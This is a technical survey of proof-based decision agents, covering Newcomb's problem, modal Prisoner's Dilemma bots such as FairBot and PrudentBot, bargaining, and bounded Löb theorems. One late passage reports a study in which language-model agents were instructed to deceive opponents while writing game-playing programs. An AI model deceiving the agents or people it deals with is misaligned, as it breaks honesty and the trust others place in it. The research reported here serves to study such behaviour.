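The argument relies on a lemma about any program that provably finishes within a known time and returns 1 or 2. ZFC has a short proof that such a program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it does. If PA proves that the program returns 1, then it does, because PA is sound. Conversely, if the program returns 1, a step-by-step record of its run can be turned into a PA proof of this, however long the run is.

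Suppose first that the predictor has the unlimited search in PA, and the agent has the limited search in ZFC. The agent tests the payoffs from 1,001,000 downwards, as modal UDT does.

1. The agent always finishes, so by the lemma ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. The predictor fills the box in exactly that case.
2. The agent can therefore prove that one box yields 1,000,000. If ZFC is sound, the agent can't prove that either action yields 1,001,000, because it would then take that action and get something else. It can't prove that taking both yields 1,000,000 either, for the same reason.
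3. The agent takes one box. PA can write out its run, so the predictor finds the proof and fills the box.

The agent gets the million because it can't work out the contents of the box but can prove that the predictor is reliable.

Now swap the searches, so that the agent has the unlimited search in PA and the predictor has the limited one in ZFC.

1. The predictor always finishes, so PA can write out its run and prove whether the box is full.
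2. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both yields 1,001,000, and the agent takes both.
3. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both yields 1,000. It proves no higher payoff for either action, because the agent would act on that proof and PA would be unsound. The agent again takes both.
4. ZFC can prove all of this in a few steps, so the predictor finds a proof that the agent takes both boxes and leaves the large box empty. The agent gets 1,000.

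The agent's weak axioms may not fully explain why it takes both boxes. PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no reason to trust the predictor. A commenter noted that one could call taking both boxes correct for that reason, but still found the result worrying. PA proves that taking one box would yield 0 and doesn't prove that it would yield 1,000,000, whereas an agent that was merely ignorant of the predictor's reliability would be expected to prove neither.

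Stronger axioms would not help this agent. Even if it searched without limit in a sound theory that also proves ZFC sound, it could still run the predictor and prove what is in the box, and steps 2 and 3 would go through as before. The agent fails to get the million because it can learn the contents of the box before it chooses.

The agent calculates what the predictor does and treats the result as settled, as it does with the digit of pi in counterfactual mugging. That result depends on what the predictor can prove about the agent. To win, the agent would have to choose its policy before finishing the calculation, or ignore the result.

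### Second-level oracles

The two cases above pair a limited search with an unlimited one, so they contain the arbitrary constant N. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* gives a version without N, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's. One side uses a halting oracle to search ZFC without limit. The other searches PA+Π₁, which is PA with every true Π₁ statement added as an axiom. Finding out what PA+Π₁ proves requires a second-level oracle, which can answer halting questions about programs that use a halting oracle.

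The proof again depends on a lemma, which says that ZFC proves that any combination of Π₁ statements and their negations is true exactly when PA+Π₁ proves it. PA+Π₁ has every true Π₁ statement as an axiom, and it can refute a false one by checking a counterexample. ZFC also proves that PA+Π₁ is sound, which gives the converse. The lemma applies to an agent or predictor with a halting oracle for ZFC because it asks a finite number of questions of the form "does ZFC prove this?", and the answer no is a Π₁ statement. The statement that it takes a given action is therefore a combination of the kind the lemma covers.

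The results are the same as before. An agent that searches ZFC takes one box against a predictor that uses PA+Π₁, and gets the million. When the agent uses PA+Π₁ and the predictor uses ZFC, the agent can prove what the predictor did and takes both boxes. The predictor predicts this and leaves the large box empty. The second-level oracle removes the limit on proof length, but the agent still loses the million, so Agent Simulates Predictor can't be an artefact of that limit.

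Slepnev's number-writing game has the same structure, since the agent proves that the human will write 9 and so writes 1. A reader of Soares and Fallenstein's paper thought that an updateless agent would avoid this by reasoning that if it always wrote 5, it would become known as an agent that nobody can bully, and people would stop writing 9. The reply was that most people agree an ideal agent should reason this way, but a proof-based agent by definition does not, and nobody had yet written down an algorithm that does.

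## Modal agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other

Newcomb's problem has one agent and a predictor that follows a fixed rule. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players can read each other's source code, each player is also the other's predictor. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its opponent gets 0.

Game theorists have studied such games since the 1980s. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's copy would defect against it. Moshe Tennenholtz later named such a pair a program equilibrium. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out,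 the program defects against a copy that differs only by a comment in the code. Barasz and colleagues, who call this program CliqueBot, looked in *Robust Cooperation* for players that respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how its code is written.

### Four players as formulas

Let X(Y) stand for "X cooperates with Y". CooperateBot (CB) and DefectBot (DB) ignore their opponents, while FairBot (FB) and PrudentBot (PB) search for proofs about them:

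- CB(X) ↔ ⊤
- DB(X) ↔ ⊥
- FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)
- PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it. PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, because it cooperates only after PA has proved that its opponent will. Barasz and colleagues call such a player unexploitable. Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and mutual defection seems to fit the code just as well. The proof below doesn't assume that the two programs have the same code. Let A stand for "the first cooperates with the second" and B for "the second cooperates with the first".

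1. From the code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. If PA proves both A and B together, it proves each of them. So PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
3. Steps 1 and 2 give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates itself. This outcome depends on FairBot's rule of defecting unless it finds such a proof.

The two programs can search for proofs in different theories, but both theories must prove everything that some common theory proves, and the argument above must work in that common theory. For example, a FairBot that searches in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" cooperates with one that searches in PA+1, although the two theories contradict each other.

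James Payor proved the same result without Löb's theorem. By Payor's lemma, if PA proves □(□X → X) → X, then PA proves X.

1. X → (□X → X) is a tautology, so PA proves □X → □(□X → X).
2. Together with the assumption, this gives □X → X.
3. Since PA has proved □X → X, it also proves □(□X → X). By the assumption, it then proves X.

This proof uses no self-referential sentence and doesn't require that whatever is provable is provably provable. To apply the lemma to a group, let X be "everyone cooperates", and let each player cooperate if PA proves □X → X. The players' code then makes the lemma's assumption true, so everyone cooperates.

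*Is there only one FairBot?* notes that Payor's condition is equivalent to FairBot's formula in provability logic. The post also asks whether FairBot is the only player, up to equivalence, that is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and mentions no third player. The answer seems to be no, because a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 has all three properties if PA is sound, but cooperates with an opponent that cooperates exactly when PA is consistent. Ordinary FairBot defects against that opponent because PA can't prove that the opponent will cooperate.

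### Defecting against CooperateBot

PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with it and gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw because, they argue, many things in the world behave like CooperateBot without being agents in any interesting sense. In their example, someone with a cold decides whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates unconditionally, yet nobody feels obliged to infect other people in return.

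PrudentBot avoids this flaw. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1 can't prove that it defects, and PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. PA+1 does prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved the false statement that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1 rules this out because it has the consistency of PA as an axiom. PrudentBot and FairBot then each cooperate if PA proves that the other does, so they cooperate just as two FairBots do. Two PrudentBots also cooperate.

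The test against DefectBot has to use a stronger theory than the other search. If both searches used PA, PA couldn't prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot would fail its own test and defect against a copy of itself. Using PA+1 for both doesn't help, because proving that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot would then require the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 can't prove. Using PA+n with a larger n for the test alone is safe, and lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents.

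In the table, the move of the player on the left comes first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

### Limits on what modal players can do

PrudentBot's formula has to refer to how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues proved that a player of rank 0, whose formula refers only to how the opponent treats the player itself, cannot provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. Suppose PA proves that a rank 0 player X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. CooperateBot provably cooperates with X too, so X's formula has the same value against both, and X cooperates with CooperateBot as well.

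No player does best against every opponent, because for any player X someone can write a program that cooperates with everyone except X. Similarly, no modal agent does best against every modal opponent, because if two modal agents ever act differently against a modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For example, TrollBot cooperates with a player only if PA proves that the player cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets a payoff of 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1.

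Whether a player is exploitable can also depend on the set of allowed opponents. JustBot cooperates with any player that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates with that exact FairBot source code and defects against everything else exploits JustBot. No modal agent can do this, because modal agents can't tell JustBot from FairBot.

Other opponents start cooperating too late. WaitFairBot, which has a setting K, defects at levels 0 to K whatever its opponent does, so at those levels it behaves exactly like DefectBot. After that, it cooperates if the opponent has cooperated at every level from K on. A player that defects against DefectBot settles on defection by some level. If K is higher than that level, the player defects at level K, and WaitFairBot then defects at every later level. So no such player can achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot for every K, though for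 a given K, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) can achieve it.

### FairBot as Newcomb's predictor

Barasz and colleagues call the Prisoner's Dilemma with exchanged source code "analogous to Newcomb's problem". When the opponent is FairBot, the two problems are formally the same. In the program below, FairBot's formula replaces the opponent's move.

```
def U():
    if PA proves "A() = C":    # FairBot cooperates
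        return 2 if A() == C else 3
    else:                      # FairBot defects
        return 0 if A() == C else 1
```

In Newcomb's problem with a proof-searching predictor, the box is full if PA proves that the agent takes one box. This matches the Prisoner's Dilemma against FairBot, with cooperating corresponding to taking one box and FairBot's cooperation to a full box. The payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 correspond to 1,001,000, 1,000,000, 1,000 and 0. Modal UDT uses only the order of the payoffs, so it makes the corresponding choice in both problems.

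Modal UDT therefore does as badly against FairBot as against that predictor. FairBot defects, and modal UDT may cooperate anyway, depending on its search order and default action, in which case modal UDT gets 0 and FairBot gets 3. FairBot exploits modal UDT only because PA can't prove that modal UDT will cooperate. CooperateBot, which doesn't reason at all, gets 2 against FairBot.

The theorem about rank 0 explains why. Modal UDT searches only for proofs about its own action and its payoff, which depends on the opponent's action toward it, so it has rank 0. Against CooperateBot, it proves that defecting yields 3, and defects. PA therefore can't prove that modal UDT cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot defects. The argument holds for any order in which modal UDT tests its actions, and also if it searches for proofs in PA+n.

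FairBot's rule solves this version of Newcomb's problem. An agent that takes one box if PA proves that the box is full stands in the same relation to the predictor as one FairBot does to another, so it gets the million. The counterpart of PrudentBot's test would be to check whether the predictor leaves the box empty for an agent that always takes both boxes. Modal UDT can't check this, because it reasons only about a universe that contains modal UDT.

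FairBot has an advantage, though, because its programmer has already decided which action counts as cooperation and when to take it, while modal UDT has to work out its choice from the payoffs. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* criticizes the whole approach for this, calling its results "of very limited scope" because they concern agents designed for specific games, not general reasoners that cooperate because of how they reason.

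### When there are several possible bargains

Mutual cooperation is the obvious agreement in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, but most games allow several agreements. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* considers four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. Constant cooperation yields 12 each, and constant defection yields 8 each. The players could also agree that either one of them defects in one round, which gives that player 14 and the other 9, still more than the 8 they would get without an agreement. Each player prefers the agreement in which they are the one who defects, and for each of the three agreements, no alternative is better for both players.

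An obvious extension of FairBot goes through the agreements from its favourite down and accepts the first one that PA proves the other player accepts. If PA can't prove this of any agreement, it rejects them all. By Löb's theorem, two such players with the same order of preference settle on their favourite agreement. Suppose instead that there are two agreements, and the first player prefers agreement 1 while the second prefers agreement 2.

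| Level | First player accepts | Second player accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | agreement 1 | agreement 2 |
| 1 | agreement 2 | agreement 1 |
| 2 and above | neither | neither |

At level 1, each player accepts the other's level 0 demand, so they again fail to agree. From level 2 on, neither can prove anything about what the other accepts. Barasz and colleagues listed this as an open problem. Versions of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining game, but do not determine which agreement to choose.

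A player can cooperate without rewarding inflated demands by accepting a worse agreement only if the other player also gets less than under the agreement the first considers fair. For example, if one player demands 14 and the other thinks 12 each is fair, the second could settle for 11 each, which the players reach by both defecting in one round. The player who demanded 14 then gets 1 point less than under the 12-each agreement.

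Researchers who tried to build this into modal agents considered having players prove weaker statements, such as "we will settle on a point that I find at least as good as point N". But if each player's idea of fairness favours itself, each gains by bargaining harder, and if both are too generous, each gains by being slightly less so. The researchers also saw no obvious way to express a second round of negotiation in provability logic. *Cooperative Oracles* later approached bargaining using oracles and the set of outcomes each player considers fair. A reader suggested repeatedly narrowing the outcomes until the players were indifferent between those left. The reply was that the method works only if each player can rule out outcomes through its own actions, and that this fails once only the efficient outcomes remain.

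Reading each other's code doesn't resolve the players' disagreement. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) points out that, given some beliefs about the other player, a player does best by its own judgment to hold out for its ideal outcome, despite the risk of no agreement. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, transparency can make this worse, because showing its code can make a player's aggressive commitment more credible. Transparency can also help, since players can verify cooperative commitments. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed using this ability to reduce the damage when the players' demands are incompatible.

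### Modal agents in other games

*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the contest to any game in which players submit modal agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, FairBot and PrudentBot form an equilibrium that the players can't improve on even by acting together. According to the post, this doesn't generalize to other games.

In matching pennies, player 1 wins if the two moves match, and player 2 wins if they differ. A modal agent's move stays the same after some level, so a player that always makes the move that would have won at the previous level eventually beats it. This player isn't a modal agent, because it never stops adjusting, but a version that stops after a fixed number of levels is one. For any finite set of opponents, a version that adjusts for enough levels beats them all. If one player picks its agent at random, some finite set of agents has nearly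 all of the probability, so the other player can choose an agent that wins nearly always. Since either player can do this to the other, the game has no equilibrium.

Three pirates can divide ten coins if at least two of them propose the same division, and otherwise they lose the coins. Whatever division they agree on, some pair can do better by taking the third pirate's share, even though the pirates can read each other's code.

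In a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players do best on average if exactly one, chosen at random, defects. Modal agents can coordinate on this even though each player chooses an agent independently, because the agents read the result from each other's code. The post finds an equilibrium of this kind, but the players must sometimes choose agents of arbitrarily high rank. Letting agents randomize their moves restores an equilibrium in every game, though not always one that is best for both players. A commenter praised the work but thought the study of modal combat was "increasingly deprecated" in favour of reasoning with probabilities.

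### Programs with a limit on proof length

Later research on proof-based players used programs that could in principle run. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell (2022) called the field open-source game theory. Their DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a search limited to proofs of length k. If k is large, two DupocBots cooperate, by a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs. Two copies of CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defect, despite the friendlier name. Each defects if it finds a proof that the other defects, so Löb's theorem gives a proof that both defect.

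Critch, Dennis and Russell left open what DupocBot and CupodBot do against each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the question for one proof system, which adds symbols for C and D to PA, with an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which.

1. Swapping C and D throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
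2. Swapping them in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot. If DupocBot's search succeeds, so does CupodBot's, and if one fails, so does the other.
3. The two programs therefore make opposite moves.
4. DupocBot is never the lone cooperator, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Without a limit on proofs, the table of levels gives the same answer by level 1. The swap works for every k, including small ones, and a table of levels can't show this.

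PrudentBot is harder to adapt to a limit on proof length. It uses PA+1 to prove that its opponent's search fails when the opponent plays DefectBot. With a limit, Duclaux and colleagues explain, the only substitute for PA+1 is a larger limit, and nobody knows how long a proof must be to show that a search of length k fails. The outcomes of two pairings in their library of eight programs depend on this. They report one answer by convention and repeat their analysis with the other.

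The results in *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* were checked in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies proofs. Language-model agents wrote most of the code, which is about 159,000 lines long, over about two months. The paper covers nine programs with limited proof search, whose pairings need 45 theorems. All 45 were first proved by hand, and an automated pipeline then proved 40 of them again. A separate Lean library by A. M. Berns covers the modal agents of *Robust Cooperation*, whose proof search has no limit.

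Duclaux and colleagues also asked which of their eight programs players would choose. Players scored 2 each if both cooperated and 0 each if both defected, while a lone defector scored 3 and a lone cooperator −1. They found three kinds of equilibrium: full cooperation, full defection, and one mixture in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. In simulations where successful programs became more common, every starting population reached full cooperation.

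They then gave programs only partial information, a probability for each possible opponent. A program cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability above a threshold. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. With a threshold of 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium was full defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. With a threshold of 1, cooperation required full transparency. These exact values probably reflect the small library, since only a few programs can be mistaken for each other. Partial information also removes DupocBot's guarantee, because its proof may concern a program that isn't its actual opponent.

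### Running the opponent instead of proving things about it

A program can also simulate its opponent, but if both programs do this, neither finishes. Oesterheld (2019) avoided this by adding randomness. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent's play against it and copies the opponent's move. Two such programs call each other until one cooperates immediately, on average after 1/ε calls, and every program in the chain then copies that cooperation. Against DefectBot, the program cooperates only with probability ε. Level 0, where every statement counts as provable, serves the same purpose for FairBot as the immediate cooperation does here. This method needs no proof search, although Duclaux and colleagues note that a successful simulation is a kind of proof of what the simulated program does.

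Language models can read an opponent's code without either method. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. That accuracy is good, but it can't replace proof in FairBot, whose guarantee against exploitation depends on never wrongly concluding that its opponent will cooperate.

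In the main experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs that played each other. Each program received the opponent's code as input, and each agent saw the opponent's previous program before writing its next one. One kind of agent had instructions only to maximize its payoff, a second to do so without deception, and a third to deceive where it helped. Every pairing of these kinds had ten independent runs, each with ten rounds of rewriting. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

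The programs' use of the opponent's code peaked in the first round and then fell sharply. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved to simple strategies that cooperate and then copy the opponent's last move. Such strategies can sustain cooperation without access to code, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether reading code would lead these agents to cooperate in a single game, as it leads FairBot to. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated which kinds of agent would spread, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable in this game. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, agents instructed only to maximize their payoff took over. The researchers used no formal verification.

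*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) starts from FairBot but uses language models as approximate interpreters of each other's policies instead of proof search. Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* is for agents that can't read each other's code. The agents commit to their moves through a shared program, and Lean checks proofs about that program, so the agents don't have to prove anything themselves.

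## What happens when the proof search is limited

Slepnev proved the guarantee for his 2010 agent with a limit on proof length, but most of the later results assume an unlimited search. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where LaVictoire and others worked on these agents, some readers objected to the use of halting oracles and doubted that all the results would hold for finite computation. The doubt was reasonable, because the results about cooperation rely on Löb's theorem, which does not account for proof length.

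### Why Löb's theorem does not carry over directly

Let □ₖX mean that X has a PA proof of at most k symbols. A DupocBot with limit k cooperates if it finds a proof within that limit that its opponent cooperates. If X is "DupocBot cooperates with its copy", PA can prove □ₖX → X from the code. Löb's theorem requires the stronger statement □X → X, which covers proofs of every length. That doesn't follow from the code, because DupocBot never checks proofs longer than k symbols.

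Replacing □ with □ₖ in Löb's theorem doesn't work. For any particular k, PA proves □ₖX → X for every X, including false ones, because it can check all the proofs of at most k symbols. If none of them proves X, then □ₖX is false and the conditional holds. If one does, PA proves X, and the conditional follows. A version of Löb's theorem for a fixed k would therefore let PA prove 0 = 1.

The derivation breaks down at the property □X → □□X. A proof that some text is a valid proof is usually longer than the text itself. The derivation can therefore end with a proof of X that is too long for the program to find.

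### Löb's theorem with a growing limit

Critch (2016) solved this by treating the limit as a variable and requiring one proof that covers all sufficiently large limits. The peer-reviewed version is *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019).

Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be an increasing computable function. Suppose PA proves, for all k above some number, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, PA proves p(k) for all k above some threshold.

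How fast f must grow depends on the length needed to verify proofs. If e(n) symbols are enough to verify any proof of n symbols, then f(k) must eventually exceed e(c log k), where the constant c depends on p and on the proof system. If e(n) is proportional to n, f(k) can be a large enough multiple of log k.

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines this last condition too loosely, requiring only that f(k) exceed some positive multiple of log k. Writing out p(k) takes about log k symbols, because p(k) contains the number k. If f(k) is smaller than that, p(k) has no proof within the limit, so the theorem's assumption holds even when p(k) is false.

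The proof is easiest to follow when f(k) = k and e(n) is proportional to n. Let h be the square root of k, rounded down.

1. The diagonal lemma gives a statement B(k) that PA proves equivalent to "if B(k) has a proof of at most h symbols, then p(k)".
2. Suppose B(k) has such a proof. Then p(k) has a proof in three parts: the proof of B(k), a verification of that proof, and a few lines that combine them. The first two parts take some multiple of h symbols, and the last takes some multiple of log k.
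3. For large k, the total is less than k. So p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, and by assumption p(k) is true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 establish exactly what B(k) claims. PA can follow them, so it has one general proof of B(k) for all large k.
5. Inserting a particular k into this general proof adds only a multiple of log k symbols. For large k, the result is shorter than h. So B(k) has a proof of at most h symbols, PA can verify this, and p(k) follows.

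Step 5 shows why the theorem needs a variable limit. The general proof has a fixed length, so it fits within a large enough limit.

For two DupocBots, p(k) is the statement that DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy, and f(k) = k. The assumption follows from the code, so they cooperate for every large enough k. Critch and colleagues surveyed about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% predicted that the search would run out and the programs would defect. Most of them imagined an endless chain in which each program proves that the other proves that the first proves something. The statement B(k) avoids this chain by referring to itself.

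Experts have also missed consequences of the theorem. Critch and colleagues set an exercise, marked "easy", about a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and cooperates otherwise. They answered that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every opponent once its proof-length limit is large enough. Any proof that the program defects can be extended by a few lines into a proof of the conditional, because the "if" part is then false. The program defects when it finds that proof, so the bounded theorem applies. The length limit doesn't prevent this spurious proof, whose conclusion becomes true because the program acts on it.

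### How large the limit must be

Critch's theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't calculate it. Critch and colleagues give an example of a limit that is too small: a CupodBot limited to 10 characters cooperates with DefectBot, because even the proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. They expected a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, to be enough in any reasonable proof language.

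They also assumed that the proof system can express every computable function, write the number k in about log k characters, use abbreviations, and verify a proof with effort proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues assumed none of these for their system. They didn't need abbreviations, and instead of the last assumption they proved a weaker bound, in which the effort of verification is a polynomial of degree 16. Proving this bound took about 96,000 of their 159,000 lines of Lean.

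The weaker bound is enough because k eventually outgrows any power of log k, but k may have to be very large first. If we ignore every constant and use base-2 logarithms, k overtakes the 16th power of log k only at about 3.5 × 10³². The bound is an upper limit, so real thresholds may be far lower, but nobody has calculated them. Critch and colleagues listed as an open problem a version of provability logic that keeps track of proof lengths. With such a logic, the Haskell program that calculates how modal agents play could also report how long each search must be.

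When two programs have different limits, one may be unable to state what it needs to prove. A proof about an opponent has to mention the opponent's code, which contains the opponent's limit, and that number may have more digits than the program's own limit allows. Critch therefore gives each program an extra allowance, G, that grows with the length of the opponent's code. He calls a program G-fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof within the enlarged limit that the opponent cooperates. Any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other, even if they are written very differently, as long as G grows fast enough and both limits are large.

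### Proving that a search failed

The bounded theorem deals with proof searches that succeed. Many agents take a default action when their search fails, and predicting that action requires proving that the search failed.

A proof that a limited search fails can't always fit within the same limit. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the theory is sound, the search fails, because finding a proof would make the program cooperate and the proved statement false. The program therefore defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure within k symbols, the program's defection would also have a proof within k symbols, and the search would have found it.

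Suppose a search up to n symbols finds no proof of X. Then the theory has no contradiction much shorter than n, because X would follow from a contradiction in a few more lines. A proof that the search failed therefore also proves that the theory has no short contradiction, so its length depends on how long a proof of this must be. Let Con(n) be the statement that PA has no contradiction of at most n symbols. PA proves Con(n) for each particular n, but the obvious proof checks every candidate, and *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) points out that the number of candidates is exponential in n.

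*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák 2016) reviews what is known about the length of a theory's shortest proof that it has no proof of a contradiction of length n or less. Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that this length is at least n^ε for some ε > 0, and asked whether a polynomial length is enough. Pudlák later showed that it is. He also raised the lower bound to a multiple of n/log² n for proof systems in which a proof can name an object with a given property and then use the name.

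*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that the polynomial bound relies on a partial definition of truth. PA can't define truth for all its own statements, but it can for statements of limited size, and every statement in a proof of n symbols has at most n symbols. PA can then prove that the axioms are true and that the inference rules preserve truth. Every line of a proof of at most n symbols is therefore true, so no line is 0 = 1.

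Friedman's lower bound also implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If PA proved its own consistency, it would have a single proof that Con(n) holds for all n. Substituting a particular large n would then give a proof of Con(n) of length about log n, which is shorter than the lower bound.

The length of the proof the agent needs depends heavily on the theory it reasons in. If that theory proves the consistency of the theory the other program searches in, then Con(n) for the other program's theory has a proof of length about log n. If the agent's theory is much weaker, Pudlák conjectures that no length polynomial in n is enough, though proving this would also prove that P does not equal NP. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains that a proof in the weak theory would then rule out only contradictions much shorter than itself.

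Duclaux and colleagues show that PrudentBot can be built with a limited proof search, but its play depends on whether the theory itself can prove Con(n) in about n symbols, which is still an open question. If the necessary proofs of failure fit within the limit, PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with a copy of itself. If they don't, all of these agents defect.

This difficulty comes from giving every program the same theory. The original PrudentBot uses PA+1 for its test against DefectBot, and a limited version could do the same. PA+1 can prove in only about log k symbols that a PA search up to k finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. The test therefore succeeds for large k, and two such PrudentBots should then cooperate by Critch's theorem.

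### A chicken rule with a limit

Nesov's version of the chicken rule checks only proofs up to a fixed length M. The agent doesn't have to prove that this check finds nothing, so the open question about Con(n) doesn't affect the guarantee.

The length of a proof about the agent's choice matters to anyone who wants to predict that choice. If PA is consistent, every proof that the agent won't take some action has more than M symbols, since a shorter one would have triggered the rule. But the proof need not be exponentially long. By a result of Pudlák, PA can prove, in length polynomial in M, that every statement proved within M symbols is true. It follows that the rule never fires and that each action has only its genuine payoff, which determines the agent's choice.

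A predictor whose limit is a high enough power of M can therefore prove what the agent will do, although the agent can't. But with an oracle instead of the limit, S had no proof of the agent's action.

### Optimality with a limit

Fallenstein, Soares and Easwaran proved their limited version of the optimality theorem during Easwaran's two-day visit to MIRI. Fallenstein promised to post it later, but no such post seems to have appeared, so the exact conditions are not public.

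Much of the modal proof still works when the search is limited. Suppose modal UDT checks proofs of up to N symbols in PA+φ, where φ lists the true outcome of each action. Suppose also that PA proves the problem is fair, meaning that any two programs that take the same action get the same outcome. The agent needs a proof that the best action leads to the best outcome. That proof applies the fairness condition to the agent's own code, which contains the number N. Writing N takes about log N symbols, so the proof's length is a constant plus a multiple of log N, which is less than N when N is large.

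For any N, the search also can't stop too early at a false conditional, for the same reason as in the modal proof.

The axiom also solves the version of the 5-and-10 problem that has a long computation before the 10-dollar payoff, because the agent reads the payoff from φ and doesn't have to follow the computation.

### Predicting an agent from its search order

An agent can save effort by stopping at the first suitable proof, but its choice may then depend on the order of its search. MIRI's *New report*, the 2014 announcement of *UDT with known search order*, describes an algorithm that predicts what such agents do when the order is simple and the agent knows it. These agents still have an oracle, but they limit how many payoffs they ask it about, recording the first one it confirms for each action.

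As Benson-Tilsen showed, that is either the true payoff or the payoff the agent asks about first. This gives a short procedure:

1. Write down, for each action, the payoff that the agent asks about first.
2. Find the highest number on the list and replace it with that action's true payoff.
3. Repeat until the highest number is already a true payoff. The agent takes that action.

For example, suppose the agent has three actions.

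| Action | Payoff asked about first | True payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose actions 1, 2 and 3 start with the numbers 50, 40 and 20, and their true payoffs are 10, 30 and 100. Action 1 has the highest number, so the agent checks it first, and its number drops to 10. Action 2 is now the highest, so the agent checks it next, and its number drops to 30. That is still higher than action 3's 20, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 30 without checking action 3. If it had first asked whether action 3's payoff was above 30, it would have got 100.

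Binary search safely reduces the number of questions an agent must ask. With 10 actions and 1,000 outcomes, modal UDT can need 10,000 questions. The binary-search variant asks, for each action, whether PA proves that it yields at least a certain payoff. It starts in the middle of the payoff range and moves up if any answer is yes and down otherwise. In about 10 rounds of 10 questions, it finds the highest provable lower bound and takes the corresponding action.

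Starting the search at a middle outcome does no harm. If PA refuted some action, the answer to every question about that action would be yes, so the search would climb to the best outcome. As with modal UDT, the agent would then either get the best outcome or take an action that PA had refuted, and it cannot take a refuted action if PA is sound.

The saving in oracle questions would matter in a game that one commenter proposed for studying limited reasoners, where the agent loses one unit of payoff for each question. But a limit on proof length introduces a small flaw. If the proof of "at least 100" barely fits within the limit, a proof that derives "at least 50" from it may be a few symbols too long. A search that starts at 50 would then get the answer no and never ask about 100.

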